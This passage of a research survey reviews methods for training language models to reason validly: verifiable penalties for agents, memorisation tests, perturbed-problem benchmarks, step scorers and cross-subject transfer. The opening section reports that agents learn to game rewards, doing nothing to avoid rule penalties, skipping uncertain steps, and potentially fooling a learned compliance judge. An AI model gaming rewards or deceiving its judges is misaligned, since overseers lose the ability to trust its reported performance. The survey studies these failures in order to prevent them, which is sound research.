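A developer can avoid using a learned judge by penalising only faults that a program can identify with certainty. Li and Shi (2026) do this in *RLVP* for agents, which are models that act by issuing commands or making phone calls. They argue that a program can rarely determine whether an agent is making progress but can easily detect a forbidden action, such as deleting a database or phoning a customer outside business hours.

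Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty to the tokens of the offending action. It also gives credit when the agent does what a rule requires, such as checking a condition before acting. It normalises these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward, much as Xie and colleagues do with rubric scores.

On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the penalty cut a four-billion-parameter model's violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The model took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty and 4 without it, so it was not avoiding penalties by doing less. But it rarely solved a task under either reward, so this test gives little evidence about whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's success. On simpler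 tasks that the models could solve, violations almost disappeared and success stayed high.

With the penalty but no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap and recommend penalising specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. Similarly, the model trained with Ding and colleagues' proportional reward learned to skip uncertain steps. Li and Shi also warn against using a learned judge to decide whether an agent has complied, because the agent can learn to fool the judge.

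Few reasoning flaws meet their standard, because recomputing the arithmetic misses most of them. Penalising false equations would at least avoid relying on a judge that the model could fool, although the model might learn to write fewer equations.

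## Whether the gains carry over to new problems and subjects

A remedy may correct a model's reasoning only on problems that closely resemble its training data. Suppose a model used to average two numbers by taking the square root of their product, and training has taught it to add them and halve the sum. Five tests, in rough order of difficulty, show how widely the correction applies.

| Test | Example | What a pass suggests |
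|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems of the same kind | Find the average of 3 and 11 | The model did more than memorise its training solutions |
| Changed numbers or wording | A published problem about two children's ages, with new names and ages | The model isn't recalling a published answer |
| Changes that require another method | A car drives to a town at 30 mph and back at 60 mph. What is its average speed? (40, not 45) | The model checks whether its usual method applies |
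| Another subject | Does a drug trial's average result show that the drug will help a particular patient? | The model learned something that isn't specific to mathematics |
| A kind of flaw absent from training | Simplify 16/64 without cancelling the 6s | Training reduced invalid reasoning in general, not just one shortcut |

Changing a problem's numbers is a harder test than posing an unseen problem, mainly because the model may have already seen published problems. In all five tests, a right answer with valid steps is stronger evidence than a right answer alone.

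### Memorised test problems

If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a test and can solve a share a of the rest, its score is

m + (1 − m)a

With m at 30% and a at 40%, the model scores 58%. Training can also raise a score just by making the model recall memorised answers more reliably, which would look like better reasoning to anyone who checked only the answers.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested MetaMath-13B, a model trained on variations of MATH's training problems. It solved 32.3% of a sample of those training problems, but only 7.3% after annotators changed the numbers or another inessential detail. On problems from MATH's test set, it solved 5.2% before such changes and 7.8% after, which suggests that its 32.3% on the training problems was mostly memory.

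One safeguard is to test the model on problems written after its release. FAPO's gain on AIME 2025 is more convincing than its gain on AIME 2024 because Qwen2.5 came out between the two competitions. EntroCoT's gains on competition problems are harder to interpret because some of those problems were older.

Even when all the training traces reach right answers, a model's performance on unseen problems can depend heavily on which model wrote them. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*) collected right-answer traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned four models on each set of traces. On five other mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss traces and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces. The other three models did better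 with the gpt-oss traces by about five points.

The DeepSeek traces often switched to a new idea without working through the last one, and the models trained on them did the same. Removing the traces that switched most often raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average, even though it left less training data. The team scored only answers, so invalid steps could also explain part of the difference between the two sets.

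### GSM-Symbolic and changed numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic in 2024 to test whether models had memorised GSM8K. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the 5,000 new problems than on the originals, which the team took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

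A later analysis weakens that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a change that chance would not readily explain. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

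One of the eight, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new problems when it could write code to do the calculations, so its weakness seems to have been arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. A failure on changed numbers can therefore have several causes. The other 12 models may also have done slightly worse on the new problems, because 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop.

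The reanalysis leaves out the version of GSM-Symbolic that has irrelevant clauses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that inserting clauses or changing values in GSM-Symbolic could lower accuracy by more than 60%.

Rewording alone now has little effect on strong models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), rewording problems lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost unchanged, but a smaller DeepSeek model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, lost 9.6 points.

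### Rewarding agreement between steps

Irrelevant conditions are still a problem for small models, but one training method seems to reduce their effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, noticed that a model often gets a fact wrong in the middle of a long solution but right when asked about it separately. Such mistakes made up nearly 70% of the errors they classified in wrong-answer solutions from two small Qwen models.

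If the model usually knows the fact, its other attempts at the same problem should contradict the mistake. Their method, SSC-GRPO (step-level self-consistency GRPO), therefore compares each step with the other rollouts in the group. The model in training acts as the judge. For each other rollout j, it gives the step a score sⱼ of 1 if that rollout supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 otherwise. The step's total is

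c = Σ αⱼsⱼ

where αⱼ is 0.8 if rollout j has the right answer and 0.2 if it doesn't. A step that four right-answer rollouts support and two wrong-answer rollouts contradict scores 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.8.

GRPO normally gives every step the rollout's full advantage. For a rollout with a positive advantage, SSC-GRPO multiplies this by

w = 1 + 0.05z, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's total differs from the rollout's average. When the advantage is negative, the sign of the second term reverses, so training penalises well-supported steps less.

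Hu and colleagues tested the trained model on problems to which a larger model had added misleading but irrelevant conditions.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, conditions added | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, conditions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.7% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| After SSC-GRPO | 90.6% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 81.0% |

The added conditions lowered the trained model's score by 11.5 points on GSM8K instead of 14.6, and by 4.4 points on MATH-500 instead of 6.8. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which might have reduced the losses too. Ordinary GRPO scored 84.8% on the original MATH-500 problems, nearly as high as SSC-GRPO. SSC-GRPO also takes 43% to 46% more time per training step.

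The method corrects only weakly for flawed solutions with right answers. Since w never falls below 0.8, an invalid step in such a solution still gets at least 80% of the usual reinforcement. Agreement between rollouts can also lend support to an invalid step. For example, one rollout might cancel the 6s in 16/64 while the others divide top and bottom by 16. They all get 1/4, so the judge may well count the others as support for the cancellation.

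### MATH-Perturb and changes of method

In the tests so far, the original method still works on the altered problem. To include problems where it fails, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and had 12 doctoral students write two versions of each, changing as few words as possible. The original method solves one version, but the other needs a different, harder method. Both versions have new answers, so a model can't solve them by recalling the original answer.

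| Model | Original problems | Same method works | Another method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

All 18 models in the study did much worse when problems were altered to need a different method. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten sitting round a table are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The altered version puts the three in a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively"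 and answered 1/12.

The drop in accuracy overstates this problem, because the altered problems are also harder. The researchers read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. The rest included ordinary failures such as algebra mistakes and missed cases. The memorisation errors are still worrying, because a model that uses a method without checking whether it applies will often get the right answer on familiar problems.

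These models are from 2024 and early 2025. *RIDE* (2025) tested GPT-5 on competition problems rewritten to be harder. GPT-5 solved 26 of 30 altered AIME 2024 problems, compared with 28 of the originals, and every problem in both versions of AMC 2023. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 60.0% on the original AMC 2023 problems to 32.5% on the altered ones.

### Training against misleading hints

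More recent MATH-Perturb results come from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, who trained a model to resist misleading hints that it writes for itself. The model attempts a problem, writes a plausible hint that leads in the wrong direction, and attempts the problem again with the hint in the prompt. The reward for writing a hint is

(success rate without the hint) − (success rate with it)

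If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward for the hint is 0.5. The model also gets the usual reward for right answers, with and without hints, so it learns both to write better misleading hints and to avoid being misled by them.

The table compares Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training, after training with Seirênes, and after training with InT. InT is another team's method, which uses reference solutions to locate errors and trains the model on a correction. The last three columns show how much irrelevant text lowered accuracy, so smaller numbers are better.

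| Training | Same method works | Another method needed | Loss on school mathematics | Loss on MMLU | Loss on school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 73.9% | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 |
| InT | 94.8% | 76.1% | 7.39 | 8.25 | 17.92 |
| Seirênes | 97.4% | 79.1% | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 |

After Seirênes training, this small model does about as well as o1-mini did on problems altered to need a different method. The table doesn't include ordinary reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much of the gain on these problems comes from the hints. The model also improved from 56.8% to 70.8% on AIME 2026, which took place after the original model was trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same computing budget reached 64.9% at best.

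The InT results show why a single transfer test isn't enough. Training on corrected errors slightly improved accuracy on both kinds of altered problem, but it more than doubled the damage done by irrelevant text in school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with helpful hints may make a model rely on whatever its prompt contains.

Such hints also lower the accuracy of larger models. Leading GPT and Gemini models lost about four to five points when given hints written by the trained four-billion-parameter model.

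### Step scorers outside mathematics

Several remedies depend on a model that scores each step of a solution, and most such models were trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they work in other subjects. A small Llama model generated 16 solutions to each question, with about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects. The team then chose answers by a vote in which each solution's weight was its lowest step score, so one solution with a weight of 0.7 would outvote three with weights of 0.2. If the scorer distinguishes good steps from bad ones, the weighted vote should beat a plain majority vote.

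The gains carried over in mathematics, but scorers trained on mathematics barely helped in most other subjects. The team then further trained one of these scorers, a Llama model, on synthetic data from all 14 subjects. The table shows gains over the plain vote in percentage points.

| Subject | Qwen scorer, mathematics only | Llama scorer, mathematics only | Llama scorer, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
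| Mathematics | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Biology | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| All except mathematics | +0.71 | +1.10 | +3.68 |

To make the synthetic data, the small Llama model wrote 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, and a larger one marked the first bad step in each. The variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity, since a scorer trained on a random mix of subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics data, even on mathematics questions.

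The new training data covered the same subjects as the test, so the gains don't show whether a scorer can handle a subject it wasn't trained on. Leaving law out of the training data and then testing the scorer on law would show whether it can.

The labelling model may also have passed too many flawed solutions that reached the right answer. It was given the correct answer, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 83% of the solutions it passed and 70% of those it failed. When the team removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on the solutions it had passed fell to 7%. The model relied so heavily on its instructions and the answer that it may have passed bad steps when the final answer was correct.

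### Step labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoided unreliable labels by using problems in which a program can judge every step. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold before anyone can take it. In a block-stacking problem, for example, nobody can lift a block that has another on top. The team wrote the problems in a formal language called PDDL, used a planner to find shortest solutions, and translated the actions into English. An action scores:

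- 0 if the rules forbid it
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the shortest plan from there has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any shortest plan
- 1 if it is part of a shortest plan

This produced about a million labelled steps from 11 kinds of planning problem. The team trained step scorers with and without the planning data and tested whether they could find the first bad step in a solution. The score is

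F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the first error and b is the share of valid solutions it passes. A scorer that passes everything gets zero.

| Scorer and its other training data | Mathematics, without → with planning data | Other subjects | Unseen kind of planning problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human step labels | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
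| Llama, human step labels | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen, labels from continuations | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

The gains in other subjects are evidence of transfer, because the planning data contained no biology, medicine or law. But scores in those subjects are still low, and the best scorer in the table reached only 35.7. In mathematics, the gains for the two scorers trained on human labels came mainly from grade-school problems. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, both did slightly worse with the planning data.

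Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and found that the planning data helped scorers detect invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. They suggest that scorers trained to check an action's conditions also learn to check the conditions of a reasoning step. This would help with neglected preconditions, the most common flaw in Mang and colleagues' list. However, the labels measure efficiency as well as validity. A valid detour scores 0.75, so a reward based on these scores could discourage sound but roundabout reasoning.

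Neither study used its scorer to train the model that writes the solutions, so they don't show whether a better scorer would improve that model's own steps in a new subject.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning across subjects

The training method affects how well skills carry over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions from a larger Qwen model that had reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for right answers.

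| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning made it worse at programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found that it also changed the model's word probabilities and internal representations much less than supervised fine-tuning did. They saw a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models.

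One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while the fine-tuned model imitated a different model's writing. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on the model's own solutions might do less damage, since Qwen3-8B kept its mathematics score after training on its own ordinary traces. The planning scores also call for caution, because part of the rise from 10.7% to above 65% after training only on mathematics probably comes from a base model learning to present its answer properly.

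This suggests that training on filtered or repaired solutions can weaken a model's skills in other subjects if another model wrote the solutions. Penalties in reinforcement learning seem less likely to do so. However, neither version in this experiment had any remedy for flawed steps, and the team scored only answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether valid reasoning carries over. It may not, since many right answers on GPQA-Diamond still relied on flawed reasoning after FAPO.

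### Kinds of flaw absent from training

Most of the evidence on whether gains carry over to new flaws comes from studies of shortcuts and misleading cues. Training models against some of these reduced their reliance on others left out of training, but only partly and unpredictably. No comparable experiment seems to exist for invalid steps in mathematics.

Mang and colleagues' six categories of flaw could be used to test whether the gains carry over. A developer could train a detector on five of them, use it to penalise solutions in reinforcement learning, and count how often the trained model commits the sixth. A fall in that count would mean the model had learned something broader than how to avoid those five, while a rise might mean it was only trading one flaw for another.

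If the withheld flaw in such an experiment appears in 5% of right-answer solutions and training halves that rate, researchers would have to carefully check about 900 solutions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Human checks in this field usually cover far fewer.

### Which remedies have faced which tests

The table lists one or two studies of each main remedy and shows whether each study scored answers, steps or both. A dash means the study is not known to have run that test, though a few studies may report it in an appendix.

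| Remedy | Study or method | Unseen problems | Changed numbers or wording | Another method | Another subject | New kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by continuations | EntroCoT | Answers | – | – | – | – |
| Filter by formal logic | VeriCoT | Answers, steps | – | – | – | – |
| Add hints where a trace gets stuck | SPLICE | Answers, steps | – | – | – | – |
| Add misleading cues to prompts | Chua and colleagues | Answers | Answers | – | Answers | Answers |
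| Add self-written misleading hints | Zhang and colleagues | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | – |
| Prefer a valid step to a faulty one | Step-DPO | Answers | – | – | – | – |
| Label every step | Step-KTO | Answers, steps | – | – | – | – |
| Train on a correction of the error | InT | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | – |
| Penalise flawed right answers | FAPO | Answers, steps | – | – | Answers, steps | – |
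| Score solutions against a rubric | Mang and colleagues | Answers, steps | – | – | – | – |
| Reward agreement between steps | Hu and colleagues | Answers | Answers | – | – | – |

The methods tested on altered problems were scored only on their answers, and most of the methods whose reasoning steps were scored were tested only on unseen problems of a familiar kind. The one result for a new kind of flaw concerns cues in the prompt, not invalid steps. We therefore don't know whether any of these remedies makes written reasoning more valid when the problem changes.

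Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. *StaRPO* (2026), which presents another reinforcement-learning method, already measures both right answers and traces without detected errors, in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond. Researchers could do the same with MATH-Perturb by running a FAPO-trained model and an ordinarily trained one on its altered problems, then checking the steps behind their right answers.
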